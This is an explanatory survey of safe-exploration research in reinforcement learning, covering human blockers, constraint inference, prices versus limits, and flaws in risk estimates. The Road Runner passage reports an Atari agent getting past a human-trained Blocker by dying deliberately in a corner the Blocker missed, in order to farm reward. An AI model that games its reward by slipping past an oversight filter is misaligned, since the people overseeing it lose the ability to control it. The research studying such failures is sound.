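In *Pong*, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In *Space Invaders*, it meant shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in *Road Runner*, losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, agents had none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, agents with oversight still died, but the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame.

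Agents that received the penalty without the blocking never stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues measured how often the protected *Pong* agent still attempted one after it had mastered the game, and found that it did so in about 1.2% of episodes. Making the agent's choices less random did not lower this rate, but switching off learning reduced it to 0.3%. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting the danger as it learned, which is the problem that intrinsic fear addresses. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place even after the agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

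*Road Runner* shows what can happen when the Blocker's examples omit a danger. An agent can earn more points in this game by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker apparently did not detect the danger in that unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. If a danger the Blocker misses increases reward, training the agent to seek reward also leads it towards that danger. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which made deaths 20 times rarer.

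They chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. The human would need to understand the task much better to keep the courier out of an alley where a van will trap it several moves later.

The method's greatest weakness is the labor it requires. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a human must spend watching as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where t is the time the human needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In *Pong*, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four hours. The ratio ρ was low because a new agent attempts catastrophes constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A more careful agent therefore takes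 longer to supervise.

For *Montezuma's Revenge*, with falling off a ledge as the catastrophe, they estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. Watching those frames would take a person at least a year. Calling the human only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory would save time, but the program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

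Robotics researchers are also trying to reduce this labor. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most systems in which people correct a robot as it learns still rely on the operator to monitor it, decide when to step in and choose the correction. In the paper's system, a second learned agent decides when to step in, what correction to make and when to return control, with human takeover as a backstop. This could save a lot of work, but the human still has to notice any danger the second agent misses.

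### Inferring what experts avoid

Experts avoid many dangers that they would never think to mention. Torrey's agent could not learn anti-objectives from successful demonstrations, but *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* can infer constraints from them by comparing what the expert did with what the expert could have done. If a skilled courier takes a seven-move route when a three-move route would earn more, the shorter route probably violates a constraint.

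*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a version in which the algorithm knows the reward but not the constraint. A learner first finds the policy π that earns the most reward under the current guess about what is forbidden. The algorithm then looks for the constraint that best separates the learner's behavior from the expert's:

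$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c}\; \big[J_c(\pi) - J_c(\pi_E)\big]$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, and $J_c$ is the cost that a policy incurs if $c$ is the true constraint. The chosen constraint assigns a high cost to states that the learner visits and the expert does not. At first, the courier takes the short street, so the algorithm marks that street as forbidden. The courier then switches to the long route, as the expert did, and no difference between their routes remains to be explained.

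But the expert's choice does not show exactly what is forbidden. Suppose the short street has five cells. Forbidding any one or more of them would close the route, so 31 constraints explain the expert's detour equally well. The formula favors forbidding all five, because this separates the two policies most clearly. If only the third cell is dangerous, the courier will then refuse to deliver to a customer who lives on the first.

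The expert may also have avoided the street because they dislike hills. If the known reward does not include this preference, the algorithm will mistake it for a constraint. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that existing work assumes a single type of expert whose reward is completely known. Its method sorts demonstrations into groups, learns separate preferences for each group, and infers the constraints that all of them share. A street that both hurried and leisurely couriers avoid is more likely to be dangerous than one that only one group avoids.

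Other recent methods are designed to learn more from each demonstration or to handle more complicated constraints. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that looks for informative demonstrations, because methods that use a fixed set may need many. It does not need examples of unsafe behavior, and its tests included a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm with seven joints. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) train policies to respect the constraints that experts demonstrate, and report that this works with several constraints of different types. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) presents a method that is also meant to work without unsafe examples.

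None of this helps with a danger the experts had no reason to approach. If no customer lives near the quarry, expert couriers will never go there, whether or not it is dangerous. The algorithm therefore can't learn from their behavior to forbid the quarry, and the agent could fall in on its first delivery to an address beyond it.

Agents can also learn from demonstrations of what not to do. Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues (2019), in *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning*, trained demonstrators to walk into lava in a grid world, or into the street in *Sidewalk*, the simulated street scene that Sanchez and colleagues also used. The learner sees only which states the demonstrator visits. In the version for camera images, it receives a bonus at every step:

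$$r_+(x) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\hat N(x)}}$$

where $\hat N(x)$ estimates how often the demonstrator saw something like the current view x, and β here sets the size of the bonus. A view that the demonstrator saw 100 times earns the learner a tenth as much as one it saw once. Venuto and colleagues found that this made learning faster than with the standard and safety methods they compared it with.

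This bonus rewards the learner for approaching dangers that the demonstrations omit. If no demonstrator visits a certain pool of lava, for example, the estimated count there is low, so the bonus stays high until the learner has experienced the harm itself. Venuto and colleagues note that several demonstrators can each show a different lava cell. This works if the designer already knows where all the lava is.

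### Failing in a simulator first

A simulator lets an agent fail without harming anyone. SQRL, the method from *Learning to be Safe*, depends on such failures, because it has to explore unsafe actions in pretraining before its critic can protect the agent in a new task. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) ask how much such pretraining can protect an agent that later explores widely. They expect this protection to carry over because the laws of motion are usually the same everywhere, just as hikers can explore unfamiliar country because they already know how to keep their balance.

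The robot first learns a *safety policy* in a simulator, where it can start from any situation. This policy only tries to reach a stable state and stay there. It then stays fixed while a second policy learns to reach goals all over the space. At each step, the system estimates how long the safety policy would need to stabilise the robot, and gives it control if that time is too long.

The estimate comes from an ordinary return. The safety policy earns 1 for every step in a stable state and 0 otherwise. If it needs T steps to get there and then stays, its return is $G = \gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$, which means that

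$$T = \frac{\log\big((1-\gamma)\,G\big)}{\log\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, a return of 50 corresponds to about 69 steps. The critics learn a distribution of returns, and the system uses the average of the worst 10%, much like CVaR. In a cart-pole task, the safety policy takes over when the estimate exceeds 70 steps and returns control when the estimate for the second policy's proposed action falls below 30.

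This estimate can be wrong near a dead end. The true number of steps is infinite if recovery is impossible, but a neural network's output changes smoothly, so an unrecoverable state may look almost as safe as its neighbors. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues therefore add critics that estimate how close the robot will come to failure.

The experiments used the cart-pole task, with goals at different positions, and a simulated drone. Pretraining took 2 million steps for the cart and 2.5 million for the drone, and exploration took another 500,000 and 1 million steps, respectively. Leaving the permitted range of positions or angles counted as a mistake and ended the episode. During exploration, the cart made 27 mistakes in its worst run and the drone made 7 in its worst, while some runs had none.

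On the cart-pole task, this protection lowered the share of goals the cart reached to about 70%, compared with 98% for an agent that ignored safety, partly because some goals were close to the edge of the track. On the drone task, the two agents did almost equally well. Requiring the cart to stay within 30 steps of stability eliminated mistakes in all runs but made many more goals unreachable.

The number of mistakes depended heavily on the pretraining. One of the four safety policies for the cart led to no mistakes in any of its three runs, while the worst led to more than 25 in one run. The safety policy was in control whenever the cart failed, as in most failures of Recovery RL, because the system had switched to it too late. Before a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly, which suggests that the safety policy had been trained too little in such situations. Pecqueux-Guézénec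 and colleagues propose treating disagreement as a warning, or continuing to train the safety policy during exploration.

Both stages ran in simulation, so these results do not show how well the protection would transfer to a real robot. Wendl and colleagues did make that transfer with their race car. If a simulator contains no ice, a safety policy may be unjustifiably confident on ice, so the system may switch too late. Saunders and colleagues add that accurately simulating people is infeasible for many tasks, even though safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

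### Why trying everything is fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a theoretical reason not to let an agent control its own exploration. They consider *asymptotically optimal* agents, which eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. Even an agent in an inescapable trap meets this standard, because nothing it could do from there would be better.

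The agent must meet this standard in every *computable* environment, meaning any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired precision. The world never restarts, and it may change over time. The theorem also assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to almost the maximum possible reward forever.

Under these assumptions, the theorem applies to any event, such as the agent's destruction. With probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually has no recognisable opportunities to cause it with even a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second situation *incapacitated*, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before none of its actions could destroy it.

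The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose the courier has driven into a lake ten times, survived, and decided never to do it again. Some computable world matches all its experience so far but gives maximum reward forever after the eleventh drive into the lake. The courier cannot rule out this world, and if it lives there, it would lose a great deal of reward by never trying again. To be asymptotically optimal in every computable world, it must drive into the lake again, and the same argument applies after every further attempt.

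If each attempt destroys the courier with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε = 0.001, the courier's chance of surviving is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005% after 10,000. The chance approaches zero as attempts continue, so the courier can survive forever only if they stop.

Plaut and colleagues' "Heaven or Hell" problem shows that no agent can guarantee doing as well as was possible from the start. Cohen and colleagues show that even a weaker guarantee is dangerous. But their theorem doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed, and it applies only to agents with a guarantee for every computable world. If a designer can safely rule out worlds in which one more attempt at a dangerous action leads to a very high reward, the proof no longer implies that the agent will make that attempt.

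### When an agent may reasonably stop exploring

An agent can also avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. A *Bayes-optimal* agent assigns a probability to each possible world, updates these probabilities as it learns, and takes the actions with the highest expected return. It explores only when the likely gain outweighs the likely loss. The best-known example for general environments, AIXI, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given their theorem.

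They illustrate it with an agent that has two actions. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never pay. The chance that it pays from the very first step is 25%. With γ = 0.9, and values scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, trying the second action once at the start is worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \approx 0.59$$

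which is more than the 0.5 from never trying it. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never pay is then 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.46. The agent does best to stop, even though it will miss out if the second action starts paying at step 200.

Such an agent's safety depends on the probabilities it starts with. If it initially considers a paradise at the bottom of the lake likely enough, the Bayes-optimal choice is to drive in. If it assigns too little probability to a real danger, it will not hesitate when it should. The designer still has to give the agent sensible initial beliefs about disasters it has never experienced.

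### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose *Mentee*, a Bayesian agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee sometimes lets the mentor choose the next action, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more from watching. Otherwise, it takes the action it expects to earn the most reward. Unlike the human in *Trial without Error*, the mentor does not check the agent's own actions.

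They prove that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot keep learning much from the mentor forever. Once there is little left to learn, Mentee can accurately predict how well the mentor's policy would do, and it deviates from that policy only when it expects to do at least as well. The proof assumes that Mentee's initial list of possible mentor policies includes the real one, and that Mentee gives little weight to the very distant future.

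The full version of Mentee considers every computable world, which is impractical, so Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation. In a 10×10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

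Cohen and colleagues say that blocking is the better solution if the mentor can recognise risky actions as they arise. However, they believe that some dangerous sequences of actions in a complex environment may be so complicated and unfamiliar that a mentor would never perform them, but also wouldn't recognise the danger if an agent proposed them. Leaving exploration to the mentor keeps the agent from trying such sequences just to explore.

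It does not keep the agent from trying them for reward. Mentee's guarantee covers only the steps on which the mentor acts, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalisation could lead Mentee to destruction on the other steps. If the mentor always drives around the lake, Mentee may never learn what happens in the water, and it could still drive in if it wrongly concluded that the lake was a shortcut.

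## Whether danger should have a price or a limit

Suppose the courier has a fast route worth 10 and a slow route worth 6. One trip in ten on the fast route ends in a collision, while the slow route is safe. If the owner subtracts a penalty P for each collision, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.1P on average. The courier takes the fast route when P is below 40 and the slow one when P is above 40.

If the owner instead allows collisions on at most 5% of trips, the best policy takes each route half the time and earns 8 on average. No fixed penalty for collisions makes this the only optimal policy. With a penalty of exactly 40, both routes are worth 6 after the penalty, so every mixture of them scores the same, including always taking the fast route.

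### Who would want the mixture

Whether the mixture is sensible depends on the reason for the 5% limit. If the owner's workshop can repair five couriers per hundred trips, the mixture makes the best use of the workshop. If the limit is meant to protect a passenger, it matters when the courier chooses its route. A passenger who boards before the choice faces a 5% risk, but one who boards after the courier has chosen the fast route faces 10%.

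An owner who can say what a collision costs has no need for the mixture. At a cost of 30, the courier should always go fast, and at 50 it should always go slow. The two approaches also react differently when the value of the deliveries changes:

| Value of fast and slow routes | Price of 50 per collision | Limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 6 | Always slow | Fast on half the trips |
| 10 and 9.99 | Always slow | Fast on half the trips |
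| 100 and 6 | Always fast, with 10% collisions | Fast on half the trips |

In the second row, the constrained courier collides on one trip in twenty to raise its average return by 0.005, because a limit gives it no reason to be safer than the limit requires. In the third row, where danger has a price, the courier will accept any amount of danger if the reward is large enough. An owner who objects to both results needs both a price and a limit.

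Limits still have a practical advantage, because a designer can state one without knowing the odds of a collision. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) suggests more broadly that the problems we want to solve are often easiest to specify with several objectives.

### When a price and a limit are equivalent

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that prices and limits are equivalent in an important sense. Suppose the owner charges a price λ for each unit of cost above the limit d and pays the same amount for each unit below it. The best score the courier can get is

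$$g(\lambda) = \max_{\pi}\,\big[\,J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\,\big]$$

The value of g is never less than the best return within the limit, because the price term subtracts nothing from the return of a policy within the limit and may add to it. For the two routes, g is 9 at a price of 20, 8 at a price of 40 and 9 again at a price of 60. Its lowest value, 8, equals the mixture's return. The difference between the lowest value of g and the best return within the limit is the *duality gap*, which is zero here.

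Paternain and colleagues showed that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below every limit. No policy can meet the second condition when the limit is zero and costs cannot be negative, although a price above 40 would still keep this courier safe.

The proof describes each policy by the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any weighted average of two policies' shares, there is a policy with exactly those shares. The curve of the best return against the limit therefore never bends upwards, and every point on it is optimal at some price. As Paternain and colleagues put it, prices and limits trace the same *Pareto front*, the set of policies that cannot gain return without giving up safety. For the courier, the front is a straight line from a return of 6 with no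 collisions to a return of 10 with 10% collisions. At a price of 40, all points on the line are equally good, so that price cannot pick out the middle.

The result depends on the courier being able to mix routes. If it had to take the same route every time, its best return within the limit would be 6, but the lowest value of g would still be 8, and no price would close this gap of 2.

Neural networks raise a similar problem, because they may not be able to represent the required policy. Paternain and colleagues proved that the resulting gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in the network's action probabilities. They tested the effect in a grid world with a short route over an unsafe bridge and a longer one over a safe bridge. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the algorithm found the best policy for each price exactly, the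 gap almost vanished. The gap grew when the agent had to treat each large block of cells as a single state, and with very large blocks the agent could not learn the task.

They acknowledge that common networks are less flexible than the theorem requires, because these networks output only a distribution's mean and sometimes its variance. If such a network steers the courier where the two roads fork left and right, its average steering angle may direct the courier onto the ground between them.

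Uncertainty about the environment can also break the equivalence. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie within a range. The gap is positive there and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. A plausible reason is that the right way to blend two policies depends on the transition probabilities, so no single policy gives the right blend for all of them. An exploring agent is in this position if it must stay safe in every environment it considers possible.

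### When the right price is not enough

Even with no gap, the best price may not determine what the agent should do. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent patrols three places. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of two posts and as much of the rest as possible at a base. It can stay at a post but must leave the base after one step. Choosing at random between the two moves available in each place solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each.

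Suppose we replace the two requirements with rewards for time at each post, and time at the base is worth 1. If both posts are worth less than 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time, and the posts get too little of its time. If one post is worth more than 1 and more than the other, the agent stays there forever. If both are worth exactly 1, every policy is optimal, so the rewards give the agent no guidance.

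Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such cases are common. At any fixed price, at least one of the best policies is not random. So when the limit calls for a random policy, several policies must tie for the best score at the best price, and some of them may break the limit. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) likewise find in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that a wider class of problems, including constrained ones, cannot be expressed with a reward function that stays fixed over time.

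Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose continuing to change the price after training. The agent first learns a good policy for every price, with the price as an extra input. After deployment, it updates the price based on its own record and switches policies accordingly.

Suppose the courier adds 19 to its price after a collision and subtracts 1 after a safe trip. It takes the fast route when the price is below 40 and the slow one when it is above. On average it makes ten fast trips, with a collision on the last, and then ten slow ones until the price is back at 40. The Lagrangian courier described earlier also alternated between routes, which looked like a fault because training could stop on either one. This courier solves the problem by alternating, as long as it keeps doing so.

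They prove that such an agent satisfies its constraints in the long run with probability 1 and comes close to the best return, if some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin and the agent's record gives unbiased estimates. In a simulation with four regions to patrol, the agent met all four requirements in each of 100 runs. On the three-place problem, they also tried an ordinary primal-dual method, which fell further behind on its requirements before correcting itself because it had to relearn its policy each time the penalty weights changed.

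This guarantee covers averages over an endless run, which suits a patrol and may suit a repair budget, but does not suit irreversible harm. A good record also makes the courier less careful. After a lucky run of 40 safe trips on the fast route, the price on danger could fall from 40 to zero, and the courier would then have at least three more collisions before switching to the slow route. The price cannot go below zero, so further safe trips would not raise that number.

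### The smallest sufficient penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) defend using a single reward. They argue that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward function, so it would be better to find the right penalty. They start from the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's claim that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of one reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues show that this holds only for goals that meet certain implicit requirements. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid the difficulty with mixtures by using a simpler criterion than a 5% limit. They call a policy safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of failure from every state.

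They look for the highest reward that an agent can receive on failure while its best policy is still safe in this sense. Their answer, the *Minmax penalty*, is

$$\bar r = \min\Big\{\,r_{\min},\ (r_{\min} - r_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\,\Big\}$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards in the original task. The *diameter* D is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to finish an episode. The *controllability* C measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. It is the smallest difference that switching between two policies makes to the probability of a safe ending, measured in the state where those policies differ most. The penalty has to be larger if episodes are longer, because the agent might fail on purpose to avoid a long and costly trip, or if choices make less difference to safety.

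If we treat each of the courier's routes as a single step, $r_{\min}$ is 6, $r_{\max}$ is 10, D is 1 and C is 0.1. The formula then gives a failure reward of −40. This replaces the 10 the courier would otherwise have earned, so it is equivalent to a penalty of 50. But any failure reward below −30 is enough to make the courier take the slow route. The formula's penalty is therefore sufficient but larger than necessary, which contradicts the theorem's claim that any milder value leads to an unsafe policy. Read literally, the definition also fails if the courier has two equally safe routes, because C is then zero.

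An agent cannot easily measure C or D while it learns, since both depend on every possible policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues replace the formula with a running estimate based on the values the agent has already learned:

$$\bar r \approx \min\{\,r_{\min},\ V_{\min} - V_{\max}\,\}$$

where $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest state values seen so far. This sets C to 1, which they justify for deterministic environments. Elsewhere, they expect the penalty to grow as accidents lower the agent's value estimates. For the courier, it may not grow enough. The values start at zero and can rise to 10, which gives a failure reward of about −10. The fast route is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the courier keeps taking it.

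The estimated penalty did better than fixed ones in their experiments. In a grid world with lava, where the agent sometimes slipped, small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty was a good compromise, and it grew as slips became more frequent.

Their main comparison used a harder version of a Safety Gym task, in which touching a hazard ended the episode. They added the estimated penalty to TRPO and compared the result with plain TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO over ten runs. The cost limit was zero for the constrained methods. The other three agents earned high returns but kept failing relatively often. The agent with the estimated penalty failed far less often, during training and at the end, and still learned the task, though with a lower return.

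This shows that a well-chosen penalty can beat standard constrained algorithms, but it is weaker evidence about limits in general. With a limit of zero, a Lagrange multiplier cannot fall, so TRPO-Lagrangian was also using a penalty, which should have kept growing until the failures stopped. The constrained agents didn't get their failures down to the limit, which suggests a problem with how they learned rather than with the limit itself. A limit of 5% would have tested the case where penalties and limits really differ.

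The method also assumes that failure ends the episode. In the original version of the task, where the robot continues after touching a hazard, the agent with the penalty was still the safest but struggled to earn rewards. The penalty does not distinguish between degrees of harm either. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give the example of breaking a vase and hitting a baby, which would need different weights.

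### A weight that rises and a weight that falls

A Lagrange multiplier rises when the agent causes too much harm, whereas Torrey's risk weight β changes with delay. It starts at 100 and falls each time the agent acts by its formula without completing the current objective, reaching about 0.004 after 1,000 such actions.

Torrey's agent gives itself −100 for a collision. If we ignore discounting, an accurate risk estimate for the fast route is therefore 10, and β sets the price of each collision at 100β. This price starts at 10,000 and falls to about 0.43 after 1,000 actions.

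This decline may never matter while the slow route is open, because every delivery resets β. But suppose roadworks close the slow route and the courier can only take the fast route or wait, which earns nothing. The fast route becomes better than waiting once the price drops below 100, after 459 actions. A courier with a fixed price of 10,000 would wait forever, as would one with a limit of zero. The case for Torrey's design is that many tasks can't be completed without some risk, and an agent that overestimates danger needs a way to become less cautious.

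The danger is that β has no minimum, although Torrey set one for her exploration rate. If nine trips in ten on the remaining road ended in a collision, the courier would still wait at first, but after 677 actions it would set off. Collisions would not restore its caution, since only completing an objective or reaching a checkpoint resets β. They would raise its risk estimate, but the estimate for a single hazard can't exceed 100, while β can get arbitrarily close to zero. An objective can remain unfinished because it is deadly, so the courier may become least cautious where caution is justified.

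A floor of 0.5 on β would solve this example, because the price could not drop below 50 and the courier would accept the road with 10% collisions but never the one with 90%. To choose the floor, someone would again have to decide how much a collision matters. Alternatively, β could be allowed to fall only while the agent's failure rate stays within a limit. This would combine Torrey's remedy for excessive caution with the way a multiplier responds to harm.

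### Whether a limit makes exploration safer

A new courier can't use a price or a limit to find out which road is dangerous. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong with Aray, who worked on Safety Gym, and others, the user evhub argued that constraints belong more to specifying the goal than to exploring safely. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, by Roy, Girgis and colleagues, similarly presents constraints as a way to tell an agent how to behave.

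Evhub distinguishes two reasons to explore. An agent may look around a corner to earn more reward in the current episode, which ordinary training already encourages. It may also try a strange action only to collect data for later episodes. This usually lowers its current reward, so designers have to add this kind of exploration deliberately. On this view, safe exploration research aims to make the second kind less harmful. A limit on collisions mostly changes what counts as a good policy, and it helps with exploration only to the extent that it restrains those experimental actions.

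The two-route example supports this. With a 5% limit and no prior knowledge, the courier can't know that it should use the fast route for only half its trips until it has had some collisions there. But a limit can do more if the algorithm applies it to every episode, as DOPE does when it restricts its use of an unfamiliar alley.

Aray doubted that the distinction would last, because episodes may become obsolete. People learn without them, and an agent that learns continuously has no later episode to collect data for. Aray also expected a smooth range between what we want and what we don't. Crashing a robot arm into a table is an accident, but moving it in a way that wears out its joints is also undesirable. A price suits the wear, since a little more wear is only a little worse, while a limit may suit the crash.

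Another participant suggested judging exploration by *regret*, the total reward lost while learning. An agent with low regret would have to avoid catastrophes if the penalty for them were large enough. This measure requires setting a penalty, in units of reward, for each catastrophe. Achiam also recommends regret, but measured as the cost rate, which doesn't require converting harm into reward.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

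An experiment could show which method reaches a given level of safety with the least harm during training. It can't settle the part of the disagreement that is about what owners want, such as whether a 5% limit is one the owner really means or just a guess.

Every agent would need the same learning algorithm, risk estimates and early experience, and only the rule for weighing danger would differ. The rules compared would be a range of fixed penalties, an ordinary multiplier, a multiplier that keeps changing during deployment, the estimated Minmax penalty, and Torrey's β with and without a floor. The environments should be small enough to calculate the Pareto front exactly, so that any shortfall could be traced to learning. Some should have a limit that only a mixture can meet, and others should have no safe way to finish.

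The count of failures must include those from tuning. If an owner tries five prices before finding a good one, the collisions in all five training runs count, as do those from tuning the step size of a multiplier. The final policies would then need enough test trips to measure their failure rates. With 1,000 trips, the measured rate would usually fall within about 1.4 percentage points of a true rate of 5%.

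Limits would mainly be a convenience for the designer unless multipliers reached the front with fewer total failures than fixed prices, which would give limits a practical advantage too. The decisive test of Torrey's β would be in environments where the only way to finish is dangerous. A falling weight would be justified if the agent completed the tasks that were worth their risks and kept refusing the rest.

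## What a cumulative risk estimate measures and where it errs

A penalty or limit on risk is only as good as the risk estimate it uses, and the same estimate can describe situations that call for different precautions. Suppose Torrey's courier has a risk estimate of 10 for some move, on her scale where an immediate, certain collision counts as 100. The courier might have a 10% chance of colliding on that move, or two vans might each have a 5% chance of hitting it. It might be certain to collide 22 moves later. Or it might have collided once after making the move and never tried it again, in which case the true odds are unknown.

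### Small risks and distant harm

If the courier has a 0.1% chance of colliding at each step, its chance of colliding within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A rule that accepts any step with a risk below 1% would accept all 1,000. A cumulative estimate is meant to account for this by adding up the risk of later steps, but discounting gives distant steps little weight. The table shows the exact estimate for two situations, where 100 again means an immediate, certain failure.

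| Discount factor | Certain failure on step 20 | 0.1% chance of failure at each of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 82.6 | 9.1 |
| 0.999 | 98.1 | 43.3 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 100 | 63.2 |

With γ = 0.9, the value Torrey uses, the discounted risk estimate is 13.5% for an alley where a van is certain to hit the courier on the twentieth step, and 20% for a road with a 20% chance of a collision on the first step. The courier would therefore choose the alley. The estimate equals the probability of failure for a courier that has a 10% chance of retiring after every step, so it is a reasonable measure for trips of about ten steps but a poor one for trips of a thousand.

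Geibel and Wysotzki's undiscounted probability of failure works well if every trip ends. If the courier never stops working, even a tiny risk that it can't avoid will eventually cause a failure. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *EigenSafe* that the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero from every state, so it can't distinguish a safer state from a more dangerous one. A fixed look-ahead of, say, 50 steps avoids this problem but ignores a collision on step 51.

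### Keeping only the worst moment

Some estimates don't add harm up at all. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, present a monitor for robot arms that have learned a task by imitation. They argue that a sum of rewards is unsuitable here because a single violation spoils the whole attempt. Their monitor uses a score h, between −1 and 1, which is positive as long as the robot can see the object, recognise it and get a good grip on it. A critic then learns

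$$Q(s,a) = \min\big\{h(s,a),\ \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))\big\}$$

where π is the robot's own policy. Without discounting, an attempt is worth exactly as much as its worst moment. Suppose one attempt scores 0.6, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.6 over four steps, and another scores 0.3 every time. The first has the higher total, 1.6 against 1.2, but its minimum is −0.2 and the other's is 0.3.

Discounting shrinks this kind of estimate without changing its sign. With γ = 0.9, a score of −1 on the twentieth step gives a value of −0.135. An exact critic would still flag the attempt as unsafe, but a neural network with errors of around 0.2 might miss it.

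The critic in FAITH, which tracks peak harm instead, can get even the sign wrong. Zhang and colleagues train it towards the target

$$y = (1-\gamma_h)\,h(s) + \gamma_h \max\big\{h(s),\ Q_h(s',a')\big\}$$

where h is now the harm function, which is positive during a violation, and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. The first term mixes the present harm into every update. Suppose the harm is −3 until an unavoidable violation takes it to +1. At n steps before the violation, the estimate is $-3 + 4\gamma_h^{\,n}$. With $\gamma_h$ = 0.9, this is already below zero three steps ahead, so the critic rates a certain violation as safe. With $\gamma_h$ = 0.99, the same thing happens 29 steps ahead. Zhang and colleagues accordingly treat a negative value as a practical estimate of safety rather than a certificate.

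Worst-moment estimates have another weakness in random environments, because they are not probabilities. Suppose a move leads to a peak harm of −3 nine times in ten and +5 otherwise. A critic that averages these outcomes gives −2.2, which counts as safe, although one attempt in ten ends in a serious violation. FAITH's theory avoids this problem by assuming that the same action in the same state always has the same result, but that isn't true on a road where vans move unpredictably.

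### Two vans at once

Torrey's agent adds up one estimate for each van, and each estimate assumes that the courier's next move will be the best one for avoiding that van. Suppose a move takes the courier into a cell with a van closing in from each side. Going east next would avoid only the first van, going west would avoid only the second, and any other move would hit both.

The estimate for the first van is zero because the courier can go east, and the estimate for the second is zero because the courier can go west. The estimated total risk of entering the cell is therefore zero, although a collision is certain. A single Q-function for both vans would put the risk at 0.9 × 100 = 90. With separate estimates, the total becomes positive only once the courier is in the cell, where every move has a risk of at least 100.

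Cobo and colleagues tried to avoid a similar problem with bombs in *Space Invaders* by estimating danger under random moves. The general difficulty is that

$$\sum_k \min_{\pi} P_k^{\pi} \;\le\; \min_{\pi} \sum_k P_k^{\pi}$$

where $P_k^{\pi}$ is the probability that a courier following policy π collides with van k. On the left, the courier may use a different policy for each van, but on the right it has to choose one policy for all of them. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

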